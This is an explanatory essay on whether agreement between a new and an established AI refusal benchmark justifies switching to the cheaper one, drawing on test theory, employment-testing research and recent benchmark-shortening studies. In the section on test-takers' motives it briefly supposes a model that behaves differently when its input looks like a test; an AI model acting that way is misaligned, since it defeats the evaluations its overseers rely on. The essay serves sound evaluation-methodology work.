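# Validating one AI safety benchmark against another: what agreement shows and what it cannot

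## The warning about concurrent validity and where it comes from

Concurrent validity is a term from test theory, the branch of psychology that studies what test scores mean. It refers to how closely scores on a test agree with another measure of the same test-takers, taken at about the same time. People who build safety tests for AI models also rely on this kind of agreement, even when they don't use the term.

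In a typical case, a team builds a new benchmark to measure how reliably AI models refuse harmful requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare or judge models. Most researchers in the area already know an older benchmark that measures the same thing. The team runs 20 models through both and finds that the models with high scores on one mostly have high scores on the other. It then offers this agreement as the reason to switch to the new benchmark, which is cheaper.

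Agreement between two benchmarks may be a good reason to switch from one to the other, depending on what the people who switch want the scores for. American psychologists have had a written warning since 1974 that agreement with a present measure should not replace evidence about the future unless someone can explain why it would.

The construct is the property that a test's makers want it to measure, in this case refusal of harmful requests. The criterion is the measure or outcome against which researchers check the test's scores. In the team's study, the criterion is the older benchmark, labeled E (for established) here, and the new benchmark is labeled N. Researchers usually summarize how well the two sets of scores match with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It equals 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when high scores on one benchmark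 go with high and low scores on the other about equally often. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.8, which most teams would consider a good result, therefore leaves 36% unaccounted for.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the kind of study the team has run. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and computes a correlation. Timing alone determines whether the study concerns predictive validity, where the criterion is measured some time after the test, or concurrent validity, where both are measured at essentially the same time.

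Their example of concurrent validity is a school that wants to measure its pupils' current spelling ability with a multiple-choice test instead of dictation. The school can give the same pupils both tests and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the other. The familiar example of predictive validity is the SAT, the American college admissions test, which colleges use to forecast applicants' grades. Applicants take it before they enrol, and the correlation between their scores and their first-semester grades months later shows how well the test forecasts.

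### The wording of 1974

The warning comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) published in 1974 on behalf of itself and two other bodies. The *Standards* states that concurrent validity "should not be used as a substitute for predictive validity" unless there is "an appropriate supporting rationale", because concurrent validity reflects "only the status quo at a particular time".

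In the spelling example, if the pupils take both tests on a Tuesday, the correlation shows how closely the tests agree about who spells well that day. The warning doesn't apply to a school that wants to know only this. It applies when someone uses the same correlation to support a claim about next year. Some pupils will improve faster than others, and part of Tuesday's agreement may be gone by Friday if, say, half the class had just studied a word list that happened to help on both tests. Even an accurate correlation may therefore give no information about how well either test predicts next year's spelling.

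The 1974 committee prohibited treating concurrent results as predictions without a supporting rationale, meaning the argument and evidence that would let them stand in for predictive results in a given use. It did not prohibit concurrent studies themselves, and it put the burden of supplying the rationale on whoever makes the substitution. The committee described its standards as ideals rather than law, gave some priority over others, and declined to judge a test developer's competence by literal compliance with each one. A benchmark team with only concurrent data has therefore not broken a rule, but it still has to justify treating those data as predictive.

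Another passage in the same edition is arguably a stronger warning to benchmark builders, though people quote it less in this context. The committee deplored studies that rest on the "criterion at hand", which the researcher picked because it was available and not because it had a place in a carefully reasoned hypothesis. A well-known benchmark with public scores for dozens of models is a clear example of such a criterion.

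### From four types of validity to types of evidence

The distinction between the two designs is twenty years older than the warning. Between 1950 and 1954, an APA committee tried to specify what publishers should investigate about a test before releasing it. The committee found that it needed four types of validity, including predictive and concurrent validity. Content validity meant that the test's items were a proper sample of a defined universe of tasks, as when a chemistry exam samples the syllabus. Construct validity was the new idea, for cases in which no criterion or universe of tasks fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure.

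The committee's *Technical Recommendations* appeared in 1954, and a companion volume on achievement tests followed in 1955. A joint edition replaced both in 1966, and according to *History of the Standards*, the sponsoring organisations revised it in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. Cronbach and Meehl both sat on the original committee, but their 1955 article was their own attempt to explain construct validity, and they warned that other members might disagree with parts of it. The article makes two arguments that anyone validating one test against another must address.

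One of them concerns the criterion. Suppose, they write, that a researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots on a certain test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings of that trait as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easy-going, but that he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and this decided the rating. Counting dots may well be just as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the researcher had four such tests, and all four correlated with one another and with the psychiatrist's ratings, the researcher should conclude that all five measures reflect some common factor. Calling the ratings "the criterion" adds nothing unless somebody has already shown that the psychiatrist's methods measure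 the trait very well.

The same argument applies when E takes the psychiatrist's place. N and E agree, so they have something in common, but E is not the better measure of refusal just because it came out earlier and has more citations.

The same reasoning warns against rejecting a new test unfairly. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one construct correlate less than expected, the correlation cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. The new test may be the better one. People first took the mercury thermometer seriously because its readings matched how hot things felt. Later they found that observers using it agreed well with one another, that it gave regular melting points, and that the kinetic theory of gases explained why mercury expands with heat. Agreement with touch, a poor criterion, was a legitimate start, but it took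 the later findings to show that the thermometer was better.

The other argument concerns a proposal by Spiker and McCandless, two psychologists of the time, that if a new test predicts scores on an older, well-established one, its users may apply whatever is known about the older test's predictive power to the new test. Benchmark makers hope for roughly the same thing when they defend their benchmark by pointing to another. Cronbach and Meehl accepted the inference only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own, meaning that, apart from noise, each test captures almost nothing that the other misses. If the correlation is weaker, the researcher must either keep the two measures separate or do the longer work of finding out what each one measures.

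The arithmetic of correlations shows how demanding that condition is. Let $r_{NE}$ be the correlation between the two benchmarks, and $r_{EY}$ the correlation between E and some later behaviour $Y$. The correlation between N and that behaviour then has to lie in the range

$$r_{NE}\,r_{EY} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{NE}^2)(1-r_{EY}^2)}.$$

If the benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and E correlates with the behaviour at 0.5, which is a respectable record, N's own correlation with the behaviour could be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.95, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.75. With E still at 0.5, the two benchmarks must correlate above roughly 0.87 before N is certain to correlate positively with the behaviour. These are the limits of what is possible, and most real pairs of tests would probably fall well inside them. But the team in the example has no evidence about where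 in the range N falls, and measuring the 0.8 more precisely would not provide any.

By 2014 the vocabulary had changed. That year's edition of the testing standards treats validity as a single concept, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. It recognizes several types of validity evidence but no separate types of validity, and the committee called the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*, a guide from January 2026, likewise says that only the statements and conclusions people base on scores can be more or less valid.

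This means that the claim "N is valid because it correlates with E" is incomplete until someone adds what the scores are for. In the 2014 committee's example, evidence that supports using a mathematics test to place students in their next course does not support using it to decide who moves up a grade or to evaluate teachers. People still use the old names as convenient labels for the two designs.

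The 2014 text is more favourable to concurrent studies than the 1974 warning. When the aim is prediction, as in college admissions or hiring, the committee favoured predictive studies because they keep the time gap and other features of the practical situation. But it found concurrent evidence particularly useful for diagnostic tests and for alternative measures of a construct that already has an accepted measurement procedure. A defender of N will cite the second of these uses, and fairly, because a cheaper refusal benchmark is an alternative measure.

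The clause depends on the word "accepted". That condition looks easy to meet in research on heart rate variability, the small changes in timing from one heartbeat to the next. Researchers test whether very short recordings can replace the usual five-minute ones by computing the same quantity from both and comparing the results. Even there, *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* (2020) says the comparison's success depends on a criterion that is relevant, valid and reliable. *The neonatal assessment manual score (NAME) for improving the clinical management* (2021), which describes a hands-on assessment of newborn infants, reports that criterion validity could not be assessed because no gold standard test existed for how an infant's body adapts mechanically to outside stress. The study instead tested whether the score could tell apart infants in different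 conditions, and left comparisons with other scales to future studies.

Researchers could have picked the nearest available scale and called it the gold standard. A gold standard is a scale that has already been validated, and few safety benchmarks, if any, have been.

### AI models as the test-takers

When the scheme is applied to AI, models take the place of the psychologists' pupils or job applicants. The criterion in the team's study is E, but most adopters care about what a model does later, when real people send it harmful requests.

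The part about time applies less directly to models. A pupil changes between Tuesday and next year, but a model does not if its developer leaves it alone, so the remark about the status quo loses some of its force. It still matters because the users, the instructions and the software around the model change, and developers release new models that were not among the original 20. Someone who adopts N today will mostly be applying it to those new models.

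The larger difficulty is that E is itself a test. Suppose the team followed the warning literally, running N in January and E on the same models in July. By the 1955 definition this would be a predictive study, but it could show only that N forecasts scores on another benchmark, which reveals next to nothing about behaviour in use. Comparing N with records of how the same models behaved with real users in January would be only a concurrent study, but a far more relevant one. An adopter has to infer later results from present ones, and conduct from test scores. For benchmarks, then, the 1974 warning covers only the first inference, and a correlation between N and E supports neither.

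The correlation provides convergent evidence, meaning agreement between a test and other tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence, its counterpart, shows that the test agrees less with tests of other constructs. According to the guide *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*, correlations with other instruments bear on construct validity, while criterion validity requires correlations with behaviour outside the testing situation. Usage was looser in 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl classed the spelling example as concurrent validity even though dictation is also a test.

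Both labels fit the team's study, and the number is the same under either, but they give readers different impressions. "N has concurrent validity" sounds as if someone had checked N against the property it is meant to measure, while "N and E converge" leaves open what the two benchmarks measure.

How much that matters depends on what the team claims. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the correlation is used only to predict sweating, it needs no interpretation, and asking for alternative explanations would make no sense. But if somebody offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, a sceptic can reasonably object that X might measure academic ambition, and that ambitious students sweat when they fail. Answering that objection takes more studies, which might show, for instance,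 that X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Similarly, a team that only wants to use N to estimate a model's score on E without running E needs only a high enough correlation. A team that claims N measures refusal of harmful requests needs to rule out rival explanations, and a team that claims N shows which models will be safe in use needs evidence about how models behave in use.

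The 2014 committee also advised anyone choosing between the two designs to check whether concurrent and predictive studies in the same field have tended to give the same results. Psychologists had such a record for hiring, and Schmitt (1984) cites a 1981 review of it which found that the problems usually raised with concurrent designs made very little difference to the correlations. Before that result could justify using concurrent studies in place of predictive ones for AI models, someone would have to show that whatever made the two designs agree in hiring also holds for benchmarks.

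## What has counted as a supporting rationale in employment testing

Employers have long faced the choice behind the 1974 warning. The direct way to find out whether applicants who score well on a new test will later do the job well is a predictive study. The employer gives every applicant the test, keeps the scores hidden, hires on other grounds, and waits until the new staff have worked long enough for a supervisor to judge them. A firm that hires a dozen people a year may wait several years for a usable sample. It also has to hire some people it would have rejected based on their scores, if the test works.

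A concurrent study avoids the wait. The employer tests current employees, who already have supervisors' ratings, and computes the correlation between scores and ratings the same week. Personnel psychologists call a correlation between test scores and a measure of job performance a validity coefficient. The employer wants the coefficient for applicants, and the 1974 committee demanded a rationale for using the coefficient for current staff in its place.

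### Four objections and a reply

Barrett, Phillips and Alexander re-examined the case against concurrent studies in a 1981 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* (Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues, 1984) summarizes the four criticisms that the 1981 article answered: missing persons, range restriction, differences in motivation and demographics, and job experience.

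The missing persons are the people a study of current staff leaves out, such as rejected applicants and employees who have since quit, lost their jobs or been promoted. If low scorers tend to fail at the job, many of them will have failed and left before the study began.

Range restriction comes from the same process. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, a 2013 analysis of British medical student selection, explains that selectors take the applicants with better scores, so entrants have a higher average and a smaller spread than applicants. Some selection has usually happened before that, because people decide for themselves whether to apply. A smaller spread lowers the correlation, just as height barely predicts who plays best on a basketball team where everyone is over two metres tall.

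When the employer has hired on the test score alone, and test and performance are related in a straight line with even scatter around it, a standard formula recovers the correlation among applicants:

$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among staff, and $u$ is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of staff scores. If $r$ is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.35 when $u$ is 1.2 and 0.43 when $u$ is 1.5.

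Motivation may differ between applicants, who have a reason to present themselves well, and people who already have the job, who may not bother. The two groups may also differ in age, sex or ethnic background. Job experience can also affect scores, since someone who has sold insurance for ten years may have learned the answers to a test of sales knowledge on the job. Such a test could correlate with performance among current staff and still be useless for choosing between applicants who have never sold anything.

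Barrett and his co-authors replied with data in their 1981 review, which found very little effect on the coefficients. Schmitt and colleagues cite Bemis (1968) as one supporting case. It compared concurrent and predictive coefficients for the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery and found virtually identical results.

The designs could also agree because two opposite errors happen to be about equal in size. Selection and departures push concurrent coefficients down. Schmitt and Schneider suggested in 1983 that experience on the job might push them up, by widening the range of scores and performance among current staff. An employer might not care why the designs agree, as long as they keep doing so, but the errors might not cancel in another field.

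### What the averages from 99 articles show

Schmitt and colleagues collected the validation studies that *Personnel Psychology* and the *Journal of Applied Psychology* published between 1964 and 1982. The 99 articles contained 840 coefficients. When one sample had produced several coefficients for the same kind of test and criterion, the team averaged them, which left 366. They sorted these by study design and calculated a mean for each design, weighted by sample size. Besides the two pure designs, they included a common hybrid, in which the employer tests applicants and uses the scores to decide whom to hire.

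| Design | Coefficients | People | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 153 | 17,838 | 0.34 |
| Predictive, scores not used in hiring | 99 | 90,552 | 0.30 |
| Predictive, scores used in hiring | 114 | 124,960 | 0.26 |

The concurrent studies had slightly higher coefficients, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time. The team suggested that the last figure is low because hiring on the test narrows the range of scores more than gradual departures and promotions do. They also coded each design as a yes-or-no variable and correlated it with the size of the coefficients. The correlations, in the order of the table, were 0.16, 0 and −0.17, so each design accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

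These averages cannot show that a given test would have produced the same coefficient under both designs, because researchers used the designs on different tests and in different jobs. Average coefficients varied far more by test and job than the 0.04 gap between the concurrent and purely predictive means. They ran from 0.15 for personality tests to 0.43 for evaluations by supervisors and colleagues, and from 0.17 in sales jobs to 0.39 in clerical ones. If researchers using the concurrent design tended to study more predictable combinations of test and job, their coefficients would be higher for reasons unrelated to timing.

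Staff turnover shows how this could happen. The coefficients for turnover averaged only 0.25, and a study of people who are all still employed can hardly use turnover as a criterion. Most of the turnover results must therefore be in the two predictive groups, where they may well lower the averages.

The average for the purely predictive studies also depends heavily on one study, which supplied 68,616 of the group's 90,552 people and so has about three quarters of the weight. Given the published spread of the coefficients, the mean of the other 98 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.44. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against the view that concurrent studies generally give much lower coefficients, but weaker evidence that the two designs are interchangeable.

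### The same test given to applicants and incumbents

A better comparison keeps the test and the criterion the same and changes only the people. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) describes one at two large financial institutions, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people. The "incumbents" were the institutions' existing consumers and the "applicants" were people applying to them, so this was not a hiring study, but the problem has the same form. The applicant groups had no range restriction, which is rare.

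The correlations for incumbents and applicants did not differ significantly, even though there was evidence that the applicants had tried to look good (impression management). This is close to the test case critics would have chosen. A small difference is still possible. If each sample was split about evenly between incumbents and applicants, a gap of less than roughly 0.07 between their correlations would not have reached significance.

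Applicants can slant their answers without changing a test's validity coefficient, the correlation between its scores and later performance. LenddoEFL's *Raising the Stakes on Psychometric Credit Scoring*, a 2018 blog post from a credit-scoring company, reports that scores for extraversion, conscientiousness and integrity rose noticeably when a loan depended on the answers. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but the direction is unsurprising. If every applicant adds ten points, the correlation stays the same. It changes only when some people add more than others, and it falls if the extra points are unrelated to later performance.

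When applicants exaggerate, a pass mark can lead to wrong hiring decisions even if the coefficient from the concurrent study is accurate. Suppose an employer tests its current staff, sees that people who score above 60 do well, and makes 60 the pass mark for applicants. If applicants raise their scores by ten points through exaggeration, the employer will admit people whose candid answers would have earned 50. The 1981 reply concerned the size of coefficients and does not address this mistake.

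One would most expect the two designs to give different results for personality tests, since people can fake these more easily than an arithmetic test. The 1984 averages don't show whether they do, because Schmitt and colleagues did not break down the results for each kind of test by design. The 2025 result is reassuring, but only about one assessment in one industry.

### The dispute over corrections

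Even psychologists who accept concurrent data disagree about whether to correct it for range restriction, and by how much. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, published in 2017, argues for correcting it. The article cites the psychologist Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging a selection examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those it has already selected. It criticizes a study of the UKCAT, an admissions test for British medical schools, for reporting uncorrected correlations as validity coefficients. Such correlations are typically very low, and readers may conclude that a useful test is worthless.

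The opposite error is to correct too much. Earlier reviewers of research on general mental ability tests had assumed typical values for range restriction and reliability. A 2019 study, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, instead took both from the same studies that supplied the coefficients. Its estimates of validity were smaller than psychologists had believed, although it still found the tests to be excellent predictors. In the 2025 comparison at the financial institutions, correcting the incumbents' coefficients would probably also have overestimated the applicants'.

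Correcting seems right in principle, but the formula needs a real value for $u$, which requires measurements from both groups. In the example above, guessing 1.5 when the true value was 1.2 gives 0.43 instead of 0.35. Schmitt and colleagues did not correct, because the large majority of their 99 articles did not report the necessary figures.

### What the Uniform Guidelines ask of a concurrent sample

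The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978, made some of this official advice. They set out how employers can show that a hiring test relates to the job. Their legal standing is now in doubt because the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that advises the rest of the US government, concluded on 9 June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then dropped its references to them but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related.

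In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed rescinding the decades-old hiring guidelines among the plans of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). By October, the commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The dispute is about disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group, even if the employer didn't intend it to. The guidelines' technical advice on samples is worth reading whatever happens to the doctrine.

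Section 14B covers both designs (text from eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of June 2026). The people in the study should, as far as feasible, represent the candidates normally available in the relevant labour market, including its races, sexes and ethnic groups. For a concurrent study, the employer should also consider how far the test focuses on knowledge or skills that employees learn on the job. An employer who combines or compares samples should check that the people do the same actual work and, where it affects performance, have done it for a similar time. If the samples differ in either respect, the study should include those differences and identify their effects. The section does not require employers to hire people just to make a study possible.

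Other provisions of the Guidelines are also relevant to benchmarks. They rule out using a test's general reputation, or how often people use it, as evidence of validity. They call for close review when the criterion is itself a paper-and-pencil test, which is roughly what E is. They set no minimum correlation for all settings, because the right level depends on the situation.

### Four conditions, and how AI models compare

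The objections, the replies and the Guidelines together suggest a general supporting rationale. Concurrent results can substitute for predictive ones if the people tested now resemble those who will be tested later, both groups have similar motives, the criterion keeps its meaning over time, and paired studies in the same field have produced the same result under both designs.

Three of the 1981 objections (missing persons, restricted range and experience) and the demographic half of the fourth concern whether current staff resemble applicants. For the benchmark team, the 20 models correspond to current staff, and models that developers have not yet released correspond to applicants. The two groups may not be much alike if the new models are much more capable or were trained differently. Developers may also have trained some of the 20 on E's published questions, which resembles learning on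 the job.

The idea of similar motives is harder to apply to AI models, because a model is not trying to get a job. The nearest equivalent is a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Since N and E are both tests, a high correlation between them cannot rule this out.

Even hiring never had a fully stable criterion. Gottfredson (1991) writes in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that there is generally no ultimate standard for validating a measure of job performance. Supervisors' ratings are subjective, while production records cover only part of the job and vary with working conditions the worker does not control. Critics also objected to using training grades as a substitute for job performance, particularly after data compiled in 1966 showed that tests predict the two differently.

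Gottfredson also warns that a measure's validity or reliability may change with extensive use, which applies directly to benchmarks. A high score on E can come to mean less once developers train their models to do well on it. AI models therefore do not meet this condition by default, even when nobody has edited the benchmark.

In hiring, the main support came from the record of paired studies. Nobody could have predicted from the differences between staff and applicants that the coefficients would be similar. In the 2025 comparison, staff and applicants clearly had different motives, yet the coefficients did not differ significantly. A good record can therefore make up for some failure to meet the other conditions, provided it covers similar tests and test-takers.

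For safety benchmarks, such a record would need comparisons of the same benchmarks with both the present and the later behaviour of many models. A team that cannot cite one does not meet the condition, and it cannot use the record from hiring instead. Even between employers, the Guidelines accept someone else's validity study only if the workers in both places perform substantially the same major work behaviours.

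Under the eCFR text, an employer whose evidence is incomplete may keep using a test if there is already substantial evidence of its validity and a study to supply the rest is under way, with results due within a reasonable time. If that study fails to show validity, the provision gives the employer no defence for having used the test.

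## Stating what the new benchmark will be used to decide

An employer who validates a hiring test already knows what the scores will decide, but a developer of AI models may not. Suppose a developer has run E, the established refusal test, on every model it has built, and now wants to switch to N, which costs a tenth as much and agreed well with E on the 20 models. The developer first has to say what it uses E's scores to decide. "Measuring refusal" is not a sufficient answer, because it names a property rather than a decision.

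NIST, the US standards institute, recommends the same starting point in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft lists defining objectives and selecting benchmarks before running them, and states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

Both tests report a failure rate, the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with. The developer could use that number in at least four ways.

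| Use of N | Claim the score must support | What agreement with E can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper stand-in for E | N's score tells the developer what E's score would be | Nearly all of it, for models like those compared |
| Ranking models | The model that does better on N would do better on E, or is safer | The claim about E, but not the claim about safety |
| Pass mark for release | A model that passes on N would pass on E | Only agreement in level near the limit helps |
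| Forecast of harm in use | Models that fail more on N will do more harm among real users | Very little, unless E itself forecasts harm |

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) provide a way to match such claims to evidence. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, meaning anything people can measure directly, or a construct, which people can only infer. Next they ask whether the evaluator measured that same thing. If not, they ask whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through a construct. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. A policy brief by members of the same team, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), has a shorter version for officials: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

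Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind. Claiming that the model is good at scientific questions in general requires evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on other scientific questions. The claim that the model can reason is about a construct, and GPQA alone is far from enough to support it.

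In these terms, the stand-in claim is about a criterion, E's score. The developer only needs evidence that N's score predicts E's, and comparing the two on the same models provides it. Of the four uses, this one has the strongest case for relying on agreement. It is also the only one that doesn't require E to be a good test of refusal, since N can still predict E's score at a tenth of the price if E is a poor one.

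### Testing a stand-in on models its builders had not used

Researchers who shorten benchmarks routinely claim that the short version can stand in for the full one. The standard check is to choose the items using one group of models, then test the short version on models that played no part in the choice. Without the second group, the agreement between the two versions could simply reflect how well the researchers fitted the items to the first group.

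*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Item response theory estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates models that differ in the trait, so a builder can keep the informative items. The team randomly split the models 20 times, each time using 75% of them to choose items and then predicting full scores for the rest. A 25-item test of refusal strictness, a trait that several of the benchmarks share, put the held-out models in nearly the right order. The rank correlation, which compares order but ignores the size of the gaps, was 0.94, and the typical error in the predicted score was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 25 random items the figures were 0.90 and 0.062, so selecting items helped, but random items already gave most of the accuracy.

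A random split has a weakness, though, because the held-out models come from the same population as the others. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per new model. Under a random split, most methods clearly beat the simplest one, which takes the average score on a random sample of items. Adding a regression to the random sample cut the average error by 37%. When the methods were built on weaker models and applied to the strongest, most no longer beat the simple average, and the only one that consistently beat it did so by a modest margin.

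These tests measured accuracy rather than refusal, but the methods failed because they depended on new models resembling old ones. A safety benchmark could easily have the same problem, and the developer's next model will probably be more capable than any of the 20.

This suggests comparing N with a random sample of E's own items. Say E has 2,000 items and N has 200. Running 200 random items from E would cost about as much as running N, if the items cost the same to run. For a model that fails 5% of E, the failure rate on that sample would typically differ from the rate on all of E by about 1.5 percentage points, however unusual the model is. If N can't estimate the E score at least as well for new models, the developer has little reason to use it as a stand-in.

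Agreement is harder to achieve when somebody writes new items, as N's makers may have done. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such items, with two expensive coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the role of E. Each agent had 16 hours to write roughly 50 tasks and a program to score them. It could query seven models and see their results on the expensive benchmark, but three other models were hidden from it. The researchers then collected fresh answers from all ten models and scored them with the agent's program.

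Their main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of models that the cheap and expensive benchmarks put in the same order. Guessing would get about 50%. They also reported the average error in the scores and the spread, the standard deviation of the models' scores on the cheap benchmark divided by the standard deviation of their scores on the expensive one. Four of the ten results show how much these measures can differ.

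| Agent and expensive benchmark | Pairs of visible models | Pairs with a hidden model | Rank correlation | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Terminal-Bench | 62% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.207 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 50% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.222 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench | 70% | 14% | −0.19 | 0.187 | 3.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 55% | 32% | 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.43 |

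The best of the ten benchmarks, in the first row, ordered 69% of all model pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SWE-bench substitute ordered 14 of 20 pairs correctly among the visible models, but only 3 of 22 when a pair included a hidden one. Someone who checked it only on the seven visible models would have thought it mediocre but usable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generated benchmarks are "far from being reliable substitutes" for the expensive ones.

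There are only three hidden models, and the pairs overlap, so the individual percentages are unreliable. A human team with more than 16 hours might also do much better. But the design is the right one for N. The developer should find out whether N's makers looked at E's scores for any of the 20 models while choosing items or adjusting the scoring. If they did, the developer cannot use those models to test how well N reproduces E and needs results from other models.

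### Agreement in rank

In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark missed the SWE-bench scores by only 3 points on average, the smallest error of the ten, yet it ordered just 43% of all pairs correctly. This can happen when the models' true scores lie close together, because a test that gives every model roughly the average score will have a small error even if it can't rank them. Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench substitute had the opposite problem, with the highest rank correlation of all but scores that were 22 points too high on average.

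A developer who only wants to rank models, as on a leaderboard, can ignore errors in the level of their scores. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, judged their shortened safety benchmarks by rank alone, using ten held-out models at a time. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, choosing six items for each model gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. The study compared an estimated ability on the short test with a percentage on the full one. These are in different units, so its agreement figures don't measure errors in level.

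Even with a high rank correlation, two tests will order a fair number of pairs of models differently. If the scores on both tests are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the tests disagree about roughly one pair in seven, or about 26 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. Most of those pairs will be models with similar scores. These disagreements are harmless if the developer wants to know whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom of the industry, but they matter more if it is choosing between two versions of its own model, which are likely to have similar scores. On one of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, so nearly all of them had similar scores.

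The ranking claim also tends to expand from "N ranks models as E does" to "N ranks models by safety." The developer can check the first claim because it is about a criterion, E's ranking. The broader claim is about a construct, safety, and agreement with E supports it only as far as E's own ranking deserves trust.

### Agreement in level

A release decision needs a threshold, and some official standards already set one. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Its reference methods also call for a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.

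Suppose the developer releases a model only if it fails no more than 5% of E's items. Three models fail 12%, 8% and 4% of E's items, and 6%, 4% and 2% of N's. Each model's failure rate on N is exactly half its rate on E, so the correlation between the two sets of rates is 1. But if the developer applies the same 5% limit to N, it will release two models instead of one. The middle model would be released because N's items are easier.

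The correlation was already perfect, so improving it could not have revealed this problem. Halving every score on one test leaves the correlation unchanged, as does adding ten points to every job applicant's score. The measures from the coding experiment do show the problem, because N's failure rates are 4 points too low on average and their spread is 0.5.

In this example, halving the limit to 2.5% on N is enough to make the same model pass both tests. With real scores, the developer would have to estimate the conversion between E and N, which requires models that score near the limit. If most of the 20 models fail between 10% and 40% of E's items, a line fitted to their scores can be very accurate in that range but wrong at 5%, where the release decisions are made.

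The developer then has to check the converted scores against E on models that it didn't use to fit the line. The average difference shows whether N is still too lenient or too strict overall, but a release decision also depends on the individual errors. The developer can check these most directly by counting the models that pass N but fail E and, separately, those that fail N but pass E. The first kind of mistake leads to the release of a model that E would have ruled out, while the second leads to some delay and a second review. Salaudeen and colleagues advise settling how much risk is acceptable before looking at the evidence, which here means deciding how many mistakes of each kind the developer will accept. They also point out that a badly chosen threshold can make a claim invalid even when the measurement is perfect, so even if N reproduced E's decisions exactly, that would not show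 that 5% was a sensible limit.

Low limits are particularly hard to check with a short test. On a 200-item N, a limit of 2.5% allows five failures. A model that would fail 4% of such items in the long run, which corresponds to 8% on E, would pass N in nearly one run in five. It would practically never get under the 5% limit on the 2,000-item E. The problem is worse for the refusal test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shortened to 25 items, because its typical error of 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points, is almost as large as the 5% failure rate that the developer allows. A test like that could rank models well and still be too imprecise for this decision. The developer could keep most of the savings by using N for the clear cases and running E whenever a model's score is near the limit.

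Changing the items in an existing test raises the same question. The Chinese standard's reference methods call for updating the question banks at least once a month, while the 90% requirement stays the same. If one month's new questions are easier, the requirement becomes easier to meet even though nobody decided to relax it.

### Forecasts, and the uses that benchmarks actually get

The claim that N forecasts harm is about what happens after release, when people use the model for their own purposes. Harm is at least partly measurable, so this is also a claim about a criterion, but the developer has measured neither harm nor anything already known to predict it. Agreement with E supports the claim only if E itself forecasts harm and the two tests correlate very highly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say explicitly that their reduced test shows that fewer items can reproduce the full benchmark,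 but not that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

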